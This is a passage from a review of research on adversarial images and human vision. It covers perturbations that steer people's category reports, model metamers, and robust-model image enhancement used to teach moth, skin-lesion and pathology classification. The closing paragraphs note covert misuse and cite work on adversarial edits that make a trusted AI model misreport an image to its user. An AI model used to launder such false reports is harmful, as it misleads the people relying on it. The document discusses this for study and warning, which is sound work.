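In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues asked whether their edits had fooled observers or had changed the picture's true category. They concluded that the hurried viewers were wrong, because people with unlimited time generally still gave the original category. They warned that anyone who fooled people without a time limit would need a better way than human labels to establish a picture's true category.

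Gaziv and colleagues are close to that position. Their untargeted perturbations still worked at 800 milliseconds, and they did not include targeted perturbations in their test of viewing time. They therefore cannot easily use time pressure to call the new answer a mistake.

There is some evidence that attacks on robust models draw other objects. Bartoldson and colleagues divided the attacked pictures that no longer fitted their labels into "ambiguous" ones, which show no clear object, and "deceptive" ones, which they describe as clear depictions of the wrong category. The deceptive pictures were the 39% on which most judges made the same wrong choice as the network. The pictures were tiny and the attacks untargeted, so this proportion may not hold for the photographs used by Gaziv and colleagues. Fort concludes from similar cases that benchmark designers should check whether a perturbation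 has altered features that matter to people before they count a changed answer as a model failure.

Very small perturbations avoid the objection, but their effect is much weaker. Veerabadran and colleagues argue that theirs left little possibility of turning a picture into a true example of the target category, and people made few errors when asked to classify such pictures one at a time. Perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30 can change most answers, but that budget is also large enough to draw something new in the picture.

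The objection is probably right about many of the successful pictures, but it weakens the result less than it first appears to. The surprising result is that a picture people call a crab exists within a distance of 30 from a photograph of a dog, and that an automatic procedure can find it. This holds even if "crab" is the correct answer. The blending test also shows that making a recognisable crab within this limit takes more than blending some crab into the photograph.

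The objection does undermine the suggestion of a malfunction. Gaziv and colleagues were looking for "bugs" in human visual processing, but if the perturbed picture contains the features of a crab, human vision is working properly when people report a crab. The wormhole claim then becomes the claim that pictures from different human categories can lie much closer together in the ℓ2 norm than researchers had assumed, though they may be far apart by a measure that accounts for what they show.

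### Guessing among nine labels

The second objection is that participants had to choose one of nine animals and could not answer "none of these" or "I can't tell". Gaziv and colleagues use "category report" and "percept" interchangeably, but a person can report a category without seeing it.

Earlier experiments relied on forced choices. In one condition, Elsayed and colleagues showed people, for example, an aeroplane perturbed towards "dog" and offered only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People picked the category favoured by the perturbation more often than chance, though the picture showed neither animal. Veerabadran and colleagues asked people which of two copies of an omelette picture looked more like a cat. They described the question as seemingly nonsensical, but the answers still showed a reliable preference. These tests detect slight biases well, but they don't show that anyone saw a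 dog or a cat.

The labels people are given to choose from can also create much of the apparent agreement between people and networks. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) studied synthetic patterns that standard networks classify with more than 99% confidence but that look meaningless to most people. Zhou and Firestone had earlier found that people could often work out the network's label. Dujmović and colleagues showed ten of the patterns to 200 people, who chose among four labels. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance.

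For half the participants, the team instead picked wrong labels that shared surface features with the pattern. A network classified one bright orange curve as a volcano, so the alternatives were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Agreement fell to 28.5%. People had apparently been using colour and outline to rule out labels that didn't fit, without recognising the object.

Something similar could have happened with the nine animals. A patch of smooth green skin might be enough to make "frog" the best available answer, even if the picture looked like nothing in particular. If "lizard" and "toad" had also been options, people might have chosen "frog" less often. The lapse correction removes only random answers from people who were not paying attention, so it does not correct for sensible guesses like these.

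For photographs of the nine animals, though, the original label was always among the buttons, so someone who still saw a dog could press "dog". People did keep to the original category when the perturbation came from a standard model. The nine-label task therefore doesn't push people towards the target by itself, and when people did choose the target, something about the picture's appearance must have changed. The evidence from Dujmović and colleagues also concerns patterns made with standard networks, whose features people often cannot use.

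A milder form of the objection survives. The perturbation might make the dog hard to recognise and add just enough of the target to decide the guess. Suppose people saw the target on a share s of trials and guessed blindly on all the others. Then

s + (1 − s)/9 = 0.60

which gives s = 0.55. Blind guessing would therefore account for only about 5 of the 60 percentage points. Educated guessing could account for many more, and the experiment puts no limit on how many.

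The objection is strongest where no label fits the start picture. Someone looking at perturbed noise has no original animal to report, so even a weak hint of the target can determine their answer. Consistent with this, the highest score, 70%, came from pictures that often looked unconvincing. The same problem may affect some of the arbitrary photographs. The 51% for unfamiliar photographs of the same animals is therefore better evidence of generality than either of the two higher scores.

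Other studies have used answer formats that would help. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) examines the reverse case, in which a large perturbation makes a picture unrecognisable to people but doesn't change a network's answer. Its test includes a "cannot tell" button and records how often people press it. Reznik and colleagues kept a forced choice between two labels but asked participants to mark each answer as certain, hesitating or guessing.

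Bartoldson and colleagues asked human judges to rate their confidence as high or low, and found that unsure judges were often right. They therefore accepted a single correct answer as proof that a picture still fitted its label only if the judge was highly confident. Gaziv and colleagues have released the perturbed pictures and anonymised answers from *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, so another team could show the same pictures with a tenth button.

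So far, the evidence that the edits stop people from seeing the original category is stronger than the evidence that they make people clearly see the target. The wormhole claim depends on both. The targeted results suggest that people probably did see the target animal in many of the pictures, but they chose its label 60% of the time and may have seen the animal less often.

### Limits the researchers admit

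The published version of the study, *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, emphasizes wormholes less. Its title no longer contains the word, and its abstract ends with the claim that the models can guide "strong and precise interventions on human perception". This claim is about control over what people report, and it does not require every picture to have a nearby route to another category.

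Gaziv and colleagues leave open whether every picture has a wormhole and whether any picture has one to every other category. Robust models may miss some wormholes that exist and predict others that do not work on people. In the researchers' view, the 90% disruption rate is consistent with wormholes being common, and the 60% targeted rate suggests that a picture usually has wormholes to several categories, but not always to all of them.

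The average does not quite support that last inference. A rate of 60% could mean that six in ten combinations of picture and target work on everybody, or that every combination works on six people in ten. With so few people judging each picture, the experiment provides little evidence about which is closer to the truth. A failed attempt is also weak evidence that no wormhole exists, because the targeted rate, like the disruption rate, is only a lower bound. Gaziv and colleagues do not claim that human vision becomes stable through anything like adversarial training.

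## Model metamers: images a model cannot tell apart

The steering experiments succeeded because people and robust models react to some of the same changes in a picture, but they can still differ in which changes they ignore. A network might respond to frog-like skin much as people do, yet give exactly the same response to patterns in which nobody would see a frog. Experiments with small perturbations are unlikely to uncover such patterns because they only use pictures close to a starting image.

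A model metamer is a synthetic image or sound that produces nearly the same activity at one stage of a model as a natural one. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) took the idea from research on human perception, where metamers are physically different stimuli that people cannot tell apart. For example, a mixture of red and green light can look identical to pure yellow light because both have the same effect on the colour receptors in the eye. Such pairs show which physical differences the eye discards, and model metamers do the same for a network. If human vision discards the same differences as the network, people should recognise a dog in any model metamer of a dog photograph.

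### Building a metamer from noise

The procedure needs a photograph, a network and one of the network's stages, meaning a layer or block of layers. A program runs the photograph through the network and records the activity A of every unit at that stage. It then creates a picture of faint random noise around mid-grey, records the activity A′ that the noise produces, and adjusts the pixel values by gradient descent to reduce

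‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

As in projected gradient descent, the weights stay fixed and only the picture changes. But the total change to the picture has no limit, so it can end up far from its starting point. Feather and colleagues ran 24,000 steps for each metamer. Each step could initially move the picture by an ℓ2 distance of at most 1, and they halved this limit every 3,000 steps.

Each stage of these networks computes its activity from earlier stages, so two images that produce the same activity at one stage also do so at every later stage, including the final answer. Their activity at earlier stages can still differ. Later stages cannot recover lost information, so the set of metamers can only stay the same or grow from stage to stage. Metamers from an early stage are usually near-copies of the photograph, while those from a late stage can look very different.

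Gradient descent never produces a perfect match, so the team kept a metamer only if it passed two checks. First, the network's responses to the metamer and the photograph had to be more alike than chance would explain on three measures, judged against a million random pairs of training images. Second, the network had to assign both images to the same category.

People then tried to name what the metamers showed. Feather and colleagues chose naming over asking whether a metamer looked the same as its photograph because people can notice background changes unrelated to the category, and a network trained only to classify need not preserve the background. Naming is therefore the more lenient test, and a model whose metamers people cannot name cannot be a full account of how people recognise objects. Passing is weak evidence for a model, since one that copied its input would pass too.

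The image experiments used 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, bicycle, clock and oven. Each picture appeared for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask for another 300, and the participant then clicked one of 16 category icons. About 20 people took part in each experiment. They saw each of the 400 items once, either as the photograph or as a metamer of it, so nobody could recognise a metamer by remembering the original. Someone guessing would be right 6% of the time. In a laboratory pilot of the same task, people categorised about 89% of unaltered photographs correctly, and the online participants did at least as well.

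In the hearing tests, participants listened to two-second speech recordings and typed the word spoken in the middle of each. They chose from a list of 793 words, so guessing would almost never succeed.

### Which metamers people recognised

Feather and colleagues first tested ten standard image networks, five of them trained on larger collections than ImageNet. The other five included the networks then ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark for predicting activity in the visual cortex. For all ten, people were worse at recognizing metamers generated from later stages of the network, and they were close to chance for the last stages. The networks classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs.

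Many late-stage metamers looked like noise, and people's wrong answers to them had no detectable pattern. Poor matching does not explain the failure, because the matches were generally close and differences in match quality did not predict which metamers people recognised. Two networks trained to recognise speech gave the same result, with late-stage metamers that sounded like noise. An earlier conference paper, *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, reported this decline in recognition for both images and speech.

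Standard networks therefore change their answers after perturbations that people barely notice, yet keep their answers when people can no longer recognise anything in the picture.

Training on category labels was one possible reason people could not recognise the metamers. Standard training rewards a network only for the right label, so the network can discard anything irrelevant to the label. Self-supervised networks learn without labels, typically by producing similar activity for different crops of the same image and different activity for different images. The team tested four self-supervised networks, and some had more recognisable metamers at intermediate stages, but recognition again approached chance at the final stage.

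Another possible explanation was that standard networks rely more heavily on texture than people do. Training on Stylized ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with repainted textures, makes networks depend more on shape, but it did not change how well people recognised the metamers of either network tested.

Adversarial training made metamers much easier for people to recognise. People recognised the metamers of all five robust image networks tested significantly better than those of the corresponding standard networks. Training with random perturbations of equal size, which does little to make a network robust, gave no such benefit. One of the five adversarially trained networks was a ResNet-50 with an ℓ2 training budget of 3, the same design and budget as the most effective guide model in the experiments on people's category reports.

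Despite the improvement, people still recognised late-stage metamers from every network less well than photographs. As in the forced-choice experiments described earlier, the short list of answers inflates the scores.

Metamers from robust networks also look less grainy, so adversarial training might make them easier to recognise only by suppressing fine noise. Feather and colleagues tested this by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels when they made metamers from a standard AlexNet, an older, simpler network. The penalty made the metamers easier to recognise, but less so than adversarial training alone did. It also tended to worsen the match between the network's activity for the metamer and for the original image. Smoothness added this way comes from the experimenter, so it isn't evidence about the network.

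Adversarial training also helped in hearing, where the team compared perturbing the sound wave with perturbing the cochleagram, a map of the sound's energy at each frequency over time that imitates the output of the inner ear. Perturbing the wave made metamers more recognisable for four of the five networks trained that way, while perturbing the cochleagram helped every network, and by more. This may be because distances between cochleagrams follow perceived differences more closely than distances between sound waves do, although the experiment did not test this. If so, the result fits the earlier argument that the usefulness of a perturbation budget is limited by the distance measure it uses.

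### Why robustness does not guarantee recognisable metamers

It may seem obvious that a network with more human-like reactions to perturbations would also have more human-like metamers. Feather and colleagues show why this does not follow by considering four sets of pictures that surround any photograph, say of a dog:

- pictures that people cannot tell apart from the photograph
- pictures that people also call a dog
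- pictures that match the photograph at a given stage of the network
- pictures that the network also calls a dog

The images that people cannot tell apart from the photograph are a subset of those they call a dog. Likewise, the network's metamers are a subset of the images it classifies as a dog. In this scheme, a network is robust if it classifies every image that people cannot tell apart from the photograph as a dog. Its metamers are recognisable if people see a dog in every image that matches the photograph inside the network. A network can meet either condition without the other.

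Suppose a network labels as "dog" every picture that people would call a dog, along with very many noise patterns, and its late-stage activity is the same for all of them. The network is perfectly robust around a dog photograph, because no small perturbation changes the label. A search that starts from noise and looks for an image with the same activity will probably end at one of the noise patterns. Adversarial training penalizes the network for changing its label near real photographs, but does not directly penalize it for labeling noise as "dog".

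The measurements support this distinction. Across 26 image networks, robustness correlated with the recognisability of final-stage metamers at 0.73, mostly because adversarially trained networks scored high on both measures and the others scored low on both. Among 25 adversarially trained networks from a public robustness benchmark, the correlation was only 0.31 and not statistically significant (P = 0.099), even though the networks varied widely on both measures.

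With 25 networks, a correlation of 0.31 is compatible with a true value from about zero to about 0.6. A network's degree of robustness could therefore be moderately related to how recognisable its metamers are, but it is unlikely to explain most of the differences among these networks.

Comparing two modified versions of AlexNet provides cleaner evidence. LowpassAlexNet slightly blurs its internal activity before each reduction in resolution. Without this blurring, fine patterns can turn into false coarse ones, an effect called aliasing that can also produce moiré patterns in photographs of striped shirts. VOneAlexNet begins with fixed filters modelled on the primary visual cortex and adds noise to the filters' output during training.

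The two networks were about equally robust, and both were more robust than the standard AlexNet, but people recognised LowpassAlexNet's metamers much better than the other's. The improvement was largest at intermediate stages and small at the last ones. Neither network was adversarially trained, so a change of architecture alone can make some metamers more recognisable.

Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training makes metamers more recognisable, but that robustness itself is not the cause. They also found no significant correlation between how recognisable a model's metamers are and a different kind of robustness, the model's accuracy on unusual pictures such as line drawings and silhouettes.

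### Invariances peculiar to one network

If robustness is not the cause, other networks' responses offer a clue to what is. Feather and colleagues presented each image network's metamers to all the others. The other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers from the standard ResNet-50, but did much better with metamers from its robust versions.

Average recognition of the metamers by people correlated strongly with average recognition by other networks, both across 219 combinations of image network and stage and across 144 combinations in hearing. People usually cannot recognise a picture that only one network can recognise.

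This suggests that many of a standard network's invariances are accidents of that network. Its training requires it to treat different views of a dog alike, as other networks and people must. But it also treats a dog and certain noise patterns alike, and those patterns differ from network to network. On this reading, adversarial training removes some of these peculiar invariances. If it had replaced them with equally peculiar ones, other networks would not have recognised the metamers any better. The standard model's perturbations probably failed to change people's reports for a similar reason.

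Each person might also have their own peculiar invariances. Nobody can check, because making a person's metamers would require knowing the full activity of that person's visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and architecture considerably reduced these invariances in networks, so a recognition system does not have to have them to the same extent. This is a fair reply to the claim that they are unavoidable, but it does not establish how many such invariances people have.

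Human vision may also discard less information than the networks do. Feather and colleagues suggest that it could represent an object's identity and its pose separately and keep both. A person could then recognise a dog from any angle, even if no stage of visual processing represented all views of the dog in the same way. The networks in the study were trained on only one task, which did little to make them keep the pose.

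Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tested the idea that each network has its own peculiar invariances in another way, by generating pictures that match a photograph in several networks at once. If the idea is right, these pictures should avoid most of those invariances. Their program takes ten steps towards a match in one network, then ten in the next, and keeps cycling through the group. They tried groups of three or four convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet-50) and groups of vision transformers, with and without adversarial training.

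Single networks again produced unrecognisable metamers at late stages. Groups of convolutional networks produced metamers that other networks could often still recognise, even when no network in the group had been adversarially trained. This is good support for the explanation, because agreement among ordinary networks had some of the same effect as adversarially training a single network.

Metamers from groups of robust transformers looked natural, but other networks recognised them poorly, so a natural appearance does not guarantee transfer to other networks. Lukas and colleagues also tested recognition only with networks. The correlation that Feather and colleagues found makes networks a reasonable substitute for people, but it came from metamers of single networks and may not hold for images fitted to several.

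*Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models* (2026) suggests that a metamer's specificity to one network is a matter of degree. Ono, Yamashita and colleagues grouped 80 image networks into 15 families of related designs and fitted each network to predict brain responses in eight people. For each photograph, they made one metamer per family that matched the predictions of all its members. On a scale where 1 is the average difference between unrelated images, the predicted responses to the metamer and the photograph differed by an average of 0.09 within the family that produced the metamer and 0.41 in other families.

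The gap is partly a result of the method, because the program optimised each metamer for its own family. Transfer also depended on direction, which was less predictable. In one detailed example, metamers from the VGG family transferred relatively well to other families, but other families' metamers transferred less well to VGG. Average recognition by "other networks" therefore depends on which designs are in the group. Ono and colleagues did not show their metamers to people.

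### Looking for the worst metamers

Synthesis from noise finds one of an enormous number of metamers, without searching for strange-looking ones. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that it may not sample all metamers evenly. The metamers found for a robust network could therefore be mostly recognisable even if the network has many unrecognisable ones that the search rarely reaches. Sampling metamers this way differs from searching for unrecognisable ones much as adding random noise to an image differs from an adversarial attack.

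In *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues (2021) measured both the typical and the worst case. They first made ordinary metamers from the second-to-last layer of several networks. People in an online survey then judged whether each metamer looked more like the original photograph or the noise from which the search had started. They chose the photograph 99.5% of the time for the robust ResNet-50 and 5.3% of the time for the standard one. This task is much easier than naming an object, because the only alternative to the photograph is noise.

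To find bad cases, the researchers searched for images that looked as different as possible from the photograph while keeping the network's activity the same. They estimated visual difference with LPIPS, a network-based measure, and used the same measure to score the results.

| Network | Ordinary metamers: people picked the photograph | Ordinary metamers: LPIPS picked the photograph | Worst-case metamers: LPIPS picked the photograph |
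|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 5.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Robust ResNet-50 | 99.5% | 51% | 14% |
| Robust ResNet-18 | 93.2% | 42% | 0.3% |
| Robust VGG16 | 95.5% | 55.5% | 11% |

The last column probably exaggerates the problem. Ordinary metamers score much lower on LPIPS than they do with human judges, and the search for worst-case metamers was designed to lower this type of score. No people judged the worst-case metamers. Still, the published examples from robust networks look nothing like the original photographs, so adversarial training does not confine a network's metamers to pictures that people would recognise.

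Nanda and colleagues also explain why earlier papers disagreed about late stages. Many visualisation methods favour smooth, natural-looking pictures, and under such a method even a standard ResNet-50 scores 16%. The choice of search method can therefore change the conclusion about the same network.

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, used another search method and found a limit to the advantage of robust networks. They started from an image that strongly activates one of ResNet-50's category outputs, then used an evolutionary algorithm to find images that kept this output active while changing the activity at an earlier stage as much as possible. Maximizing the change in the pixels mostly altered brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in the middle and late stages mainly altered texture and pose.

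Twenty-five people sorted the resulting pictures into 12 categories. Overall, they recognised the robust network's pictures better than the standard network's. But when the search had changed a deep stage, they recognised the robust network's pictures less well and the standard network's better, so the robust network lost much of its advantage. This suggests that adversarial training mainly corrects what a network ignores at the level of pixels, and does less for more abstract variations such as pose.

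However, the method may partly favour the standard network. An image generator trained on natural pictures produces every candidate, so the search cannot find most of the noise patterns that make standard metamers unrecognisable. The pictures are also only roughly equivalent to the starting image; in the version that changed pixels, the robust network's output fell by about a third on average.

### Peripheral vision and same-or-different tests

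Two other teams returned to the stricter question of whether people can tell a synthetic picture from the original. Harrington and Deza (2022), in *Finding Biological Plausibility for Adversarially Robust Features via Metameric Tasks*, suspected that people could not do so in peripheral vision, which seems to summarise the texture of each region and lose the exact arrangement of its parts. Metamers from robust networks are scrambled locally in a similar way but keep the photograph's overall layout.

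The researchers made metamers from the second-to-last layer of a standard and a robust ResNet-50. They also used an established model of peripheral vision to make texforms, which keep a picture's coarse layout and local texture. Twelve people fixed their gaze on the centre of a screen while pictures appeared for 100 milliseconds each at various distances from it. In one task, they picked the odd one out of three pictures. In the other, they saw a picture at the centre and chose which of two in the periphery matched it.

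People could almost always tell the standard network's metamers from the original photographs, however far from the centre they appeared. With the robust network's metamers, accuracy fell with distance and was close to guessing slightly beyond 30 degrees, and it fell in much the same way for texforms. Harrington and Deza conclude that robust networks represent pictures somewhat as peripheral vision does, and that this kind of representation may help protect people from adversarial perturbations.

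The first conclusion is better supported than the second, but some of the similarity between the two curves follows from the design, because the researchers had tuned the texforms to be about as distorted as the robust metamers. A picture that keeps the original's layout will also be harder to tell apart from the original where vision is less sharp. On protection, the experiment did not test people's responses to adversarial perturbations. The perturbations that changed category reports worked on pictures about 6 degrees wide at the centre of the screen, so the features that people share with robust networks cannot be confined to the periphery.

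*MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) uses people's answers to guide the search for metamers, whereas earlier studies showed people metamers generated from a network. In this method, called multidimensional adaptive metamer exploration, a robust ResNet-50 supplies only the directions in which to change a photograph, and people's answers determine how far it can change before they notice.

The directions came from an early, a middle and a late layer. For each layer, the researchers computed Gram matrices for 1,000 photographs. These matrices measure how strongly pairs of features occur together anywhere in a picture, so they describe its texture without regard to position. The researchers then extracted the main independent ways in which the matrices varied.

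Eight people then saw an original and an altered picture, followed by a repeat of one of them, and reported which had been repeated. The pictures appeared 4, 8 or 12 degrees from the point of gaze. A program generated new pictures during the session, making the change smaller after two correct answers in a row and larger after a mistake. It settled near the size of change that people detected 71% of the time.

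People needed larger changes to notice a difference in the early layer's features than in the middle or late layer's, whether the researchers measured size by contrast or by three other measures of visual difference. Any step along one of these directions changes the network's features, so a high human threshold means the network distinguishes pictures that people do not. Kamao and colleagues infer that the early layer matches human vision less well than the later ones.

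This is compatible with Feather and colleagues' finding that people easily recognised early-stage metamers but not late-stage ones, although the two results seem to conflict. A network's early stages discard very little information, so their metamers are close copies of the photograph, and people recognise them whether or not those stages resemble human vision. MAME measures sensitivity to changes that alter the network's responses, which is closer to what the perturbation experiments measure. An early layer can therefore respond to texture changes that people miss, while a late layer responds to many changes that people notice but still gives equivalent responses to a photograph and some unrecognisable pictures.

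The result for early layers is tentative because it comes from eight people, one network and a small set of texture directions, all tested away from the centre of gaze. Kamao and colleagues suggest that the result may be partly due to the network's first filters, which cover only 7 × 7 pixels and miss broad, gradual changes in brightness.

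## Making the correct category easier to see

A robust model's gradients can also push a picture further into the category it already belongs to. If the edits that make people see a crab in a photograph of a dog change features that people use, then editing the photograph towards "dog" should make the dog easier to recognise. Talbot and colleagues tested this and built a teaching method, L-WISE (logit-weighted image selection and enhancement), on the result. The method edits only the pictures people learn from, and the final test uses unaltered ones, so it bears on whether the edits do more than draw a new object, which the steering experiments left open.

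### The logit as a measure of difficulty

Logits are the raw category scores that a classifier converts into probabilities. In ResNet-50, each logit is a weighted sum of the features from the network's last internal stage, so the logit for "antelope" is high when a picture strongly shows features that the network associates with antelopes. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit would leave them unchanged.

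Talbot and colleagues compared the robust model's logit for the correct category with people's answers to 2,400 photographs of 16 kinds of animal. The higher the logit, the more often people named the animal correctly. For a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the photograph that was named correctly would have the higher logit about 72% of the time, compared with 50% for a measure unrelated to difficulty. Some of the remaining uncertainty is chance variation in individual answers, which no measure of the picture could predict.

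The team also tried three older measures of difficulty: how early in training a network learns a picture, how many layers it needs to settle on an answer, and how large a perturbation it takes to change that answer. The robust model's logit predicted people's errors better than all three combined, and much better than a standard model's logit did.

This is probably because a picture with a high logit shows clear features of its category and few of other categories, and a robust model's features overlap with the ones people rely on. Similarly, in a collection of colon tissue images labelled by seven pathologists, the logit was higher on average for images on which more of them agreed. This link between logits and human judgments is empirical, and training does not guarantee it, because the usual training loss depends only on the differences between logits.

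### Raising the logit

To enhance a picture, the program changes its pixels to raise the logit of the correct category, within an ℓ2 pixel budget. It could instead lower the loss, as a targeted attack does, but when the network already assigns the correct category a probability near 1, the loss can barely fall further, while the logit can still rise. In a small test with 20 people and a budget of 10, raising the logit improved accuracy more than lowering the loss did.

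The main animal test had 62 participants, who each saw 288 pictures for 17 milliseconds at a time. They named 75% of the unaltered photographs correctly and 84% of those enhanced with a budget of 20, so the edits removed about a third of the errors. Accuracy rose with the budget but seemed to level off towards 20, and the gains were larger for pictures that started with a low logit. The ordinary contrast and lighting programs mentioned earlier produced no such gain. The very short display left room for improvement, so the gain would probably be smaller with a longer look.

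These results do not rule out the possibility that the network makes an antelope easier to recognise by adding antelope-like content to the image. In one photograph, Talbot and colleagues found that the network had blurred or nearly erased the buffalo standing behind an antelope, which removed a distraction. In another, it had added something like a whole second antelope in the foreground. The researchers call such additions "hallucinations" and warn that they could mislead a learner.

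### Teaching unfamiliar categories

The learning experiment used three sets of pictures that most people cannot sort: four moth species of the genus *Idaea*, four kinds of skin lesion including melanoma, and two kinds of colon polyp. Talbot and colleagues first adapted robust models to each set by further adversarial training. They lowered the training budget from 3 to 1 for this, because the models failed to learn such fine distinctions at 3. With only a few similar categories to separate, they also changed what the program maximised:

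maximise z_y(x + δ) − [ the average of z_c(x + δ) over the other categories c ] over all δ with ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

Here z_y is the logit of the correct category. The second term lowers the logits of its competitors, so the edit favours features that distinguish a melanoma from a mole over features the two share.

Each participant learned one set of categories over 128 training trials in eight blocks. In each trial, a picture appeared for up to 10 seconds, the participant chose a category, and the screen then showed the correct answer. For the moths and skin lesions, the program randomly assigned the names "Ajax", "Eris", "Leda" and "Tyro" to the categories for each participant, so that nobody could guess a category from its name. The colon task used "benign" and "malignant".

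The control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures throughout. The L-WISE group's first block used only the easiest 10% of pictures in each category, ranked by the logit, and each later block raised that limit by 15 percentage points. The program also enhanced this group's pictures, with a pixel budget of 8 (an average change of about 5 grey levels) in the first block that halved in each later block. By the seventh block both kinds of help had ended, and everyone trained on the same mix of unaltered pictures. Everyone then completed 40 test trials with new, unaltered, randomly chosen pictures and no feedback.

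Groups had about 30 people, except the control groups for moths and skin lesions, which had about 60. The L-WISE group did better in all three tasks. Its advantage over chance was larger than the control group's by 58% for moths, 72% for skin lesions and 33% for colon tissue. The absolute gains were more modest. On skin lesions, the L-WISE group's accuracy was 47% and the control group's was 38% (chance is 25%). On colon tissue, the figures were 68% and about 64% (chance is 50%). Training was also 20% to 23% shorter with the same number of trials, because people spent less time on each.

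For moths and skin lesions, some additional groups received only one kind of help. Others received the help in shuffled order, which kept the same kind of pictures but removed the progression from easy to hard.

| Training | Moths: test accuracy | Moths: training time | Skin lesions: test accuracy | Skin lesions: training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 47% | 14.0 min | 38% | 13.5 min |
| Enhancement only, fading | 58% | 11.8 min | 45% | 13.1 min |
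| Enhancement only, shuffled | 53% | 15.1 min | 39% | 13.3 min |
| Selection only, easy to hard | 49% | 13.9 min | 44% | 11.5 min |
| Selection only, shuffled | 58% | 12.6 min | 45% | 11.0 min |
| Both (L-WISE) | 60% | 11.1 min | 47% | 10.5 min |

Enhancement worked better when it faded, but selection worked at least as well when the pictures were shuffled. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, people apparently benefited from seeing easier pictures on average, whatever the order. The full method was not significantly more accurate than fading enhancement alone or shuffled selection alone, although it saved more time.

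### What carries over to unaltered pictures

The learning test is better evidence than the steering experiments that a robust model's edits follow features of real objects that people can use. The test pictures were unedited, so whatever people learned from the enhanced moths must also have been present in real moths. In the steering experiments, people may call an edited dog a crab simply because the edit drew a crab.

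One difficulty for this argument is that selecting easy pictures, without editing them, helped about as much as enhancement did. Selection cannot explain the benefit of enhancement, because the enhancement-only groups saw randomly chosen pictures. But the similar benefit suggests a less remarkable explanation, that people learn faster from clear examples however a teacher obtains them. The learning experiment also had no group that trained on a standard model's edits or on higher-contrast pictures. Those changes did not help people name animals, so they would probably have taught little, but the experiment does not establish that good teaching edits require a robust model.

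The results do not fit another possible explanation, that the edits merely enlarged an obvious marker. *Idaea biselata* has a dark dot in the middle of each wing, and the enhanced pictures make it bigger, which a teacher could do by hand. If the dot explained the gain, people should have improved most on that species, but they improved least. They correctly identified 36% of *biselata* pictures in the control group and 42% in the L-WISE group, a gain of 6 percentage points, compared with 11 to 20 points for the other three species. These figures include the effect of selection, and the groups were too small for firm conclusions about single species. Even if such a marker did help, it would have to be one that the network had found on its own and that real moths have.

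A more troubling result comes from a failed pilot experiment that used enhancement alone on skin lesions, starting at a budget of 20 and shrinking it steadily. People did well while the pictures were enhanced, but their accuracy dropped suddenly when the enhancement stopped, and they finished no better than the control group. Talbot and colleagues suspect that people had learned exaggerated features and could not find the subtler versions in real lesions. At large budgets, benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. Smoothness does distinguish them from melanoma, but the edits hid how varied moles are. What people learn from the edits therefore carries over to real pictures only when the edits stay close to them, and the budget of 20 that worked best for naming familiar animals was too large for teaching new categories.

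Motivation might also have contributed to the difference, because six of the nine people who withdrew from the moth task were in the control group. If mostly struggling learners left, the control group's average would have gone up, so dropout itself is unlikely to have created the difference.

### Pathology residents

The largest later application is in medical training. Talbot (2026), in *Emulating and Enhancing Human Visual Perception and Learning with Image-Computable Models*, reports a randomised study of 147 doctors in their first weeks of specialist training in pathology. They practised classifying breast and prostate tissue for 96 trials each. The assisted group received easier cases first. After each answer, they saw an enhanced version of the images they had just judged and could press a button to switch back to the original.

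The program made these edits in one large step instead of many small ones. With many steps, each new gradient depends partly on the changes made in earlier steps, so a faint pattern can grow into an object. A single step uses only the gradient at the original picture, which mostly limits it to strengthening patterns that are already there.

| Test on unaltered images | Prostate: control | Prostate: assisted | Breast: control | Breast: assisted |
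|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 69.7% | 74.3% | 58.4% | 59.8% |
| After about two weeks | 66.4% | 68.9% | 53.2% | 58.6% |
| After about two months | 61.8% | 66.5% | 56.9% | 58.7% |

Two of the study's four primary comparisons were significant: the immediate gain for prostate and the two-week gain for breast. The two-month gain for prostate was significant in the main analysis but not in one that filled in missing data. The results are uneven, and Talbot only speculates about why the breast task showed no benefit at first. But the study extends the method to future specialists, with differences of about five points after roughly ten minutes of practice per task.

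The residents always received selection and enhancement together. To separate them, Talbot ran the prostate task with 446 people from outside medicine. Selection and enhancement each beat no help, but they helped with different cases. Compared with no help, selection alone raised the odds of a correct answer on easy test cases by 68%, while enhancement alone made no difference. On hard cases, enhancement alone raised the odds by 43% and also beat the combination of the two. Talbot suggests that the combined training used enhancement where it wasn't needed, on pictures whose features were already obvious, because it never included the hardest 40%.

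Enhancement helped people only with hard cases, whereas selecting clear examples also helped with easy ones. This is the best evidence so far against the idea that enhancement only supplies clear examples. Seeing the original and the exaggerated version in turn seems to teach people where to look when the signs are faint.

### Consent and covert use

In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues named faster visual learning and better mental health as possible benefits, but warned that the same knowledge might help malicious actors disrupt people's perception subtly and without consent. Both uses need almost the same program, with a different category as the target. The edits in the residents' study were disclosed by a button for showing the "exaggerated" picture, which someone with worse motives would leave out.

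The experiments on people do not yet demonstrate a strong covert effect. An attentive viewer would probably notice the edits that changed most answers, and the edits too small to notice barely changed people's choices. However, a visible edit could still go undetected, because a viewer who never sees the original may mistake an odd-looking picture for a bad photograph.

Anyone who wants to mislead people with an image may also have an easier way. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) warns about edits that leave a picture looking normal to the user but change what a trusted AI model reports about it. The user then gets a false belief from the model's answer rather than from looking at the picture.

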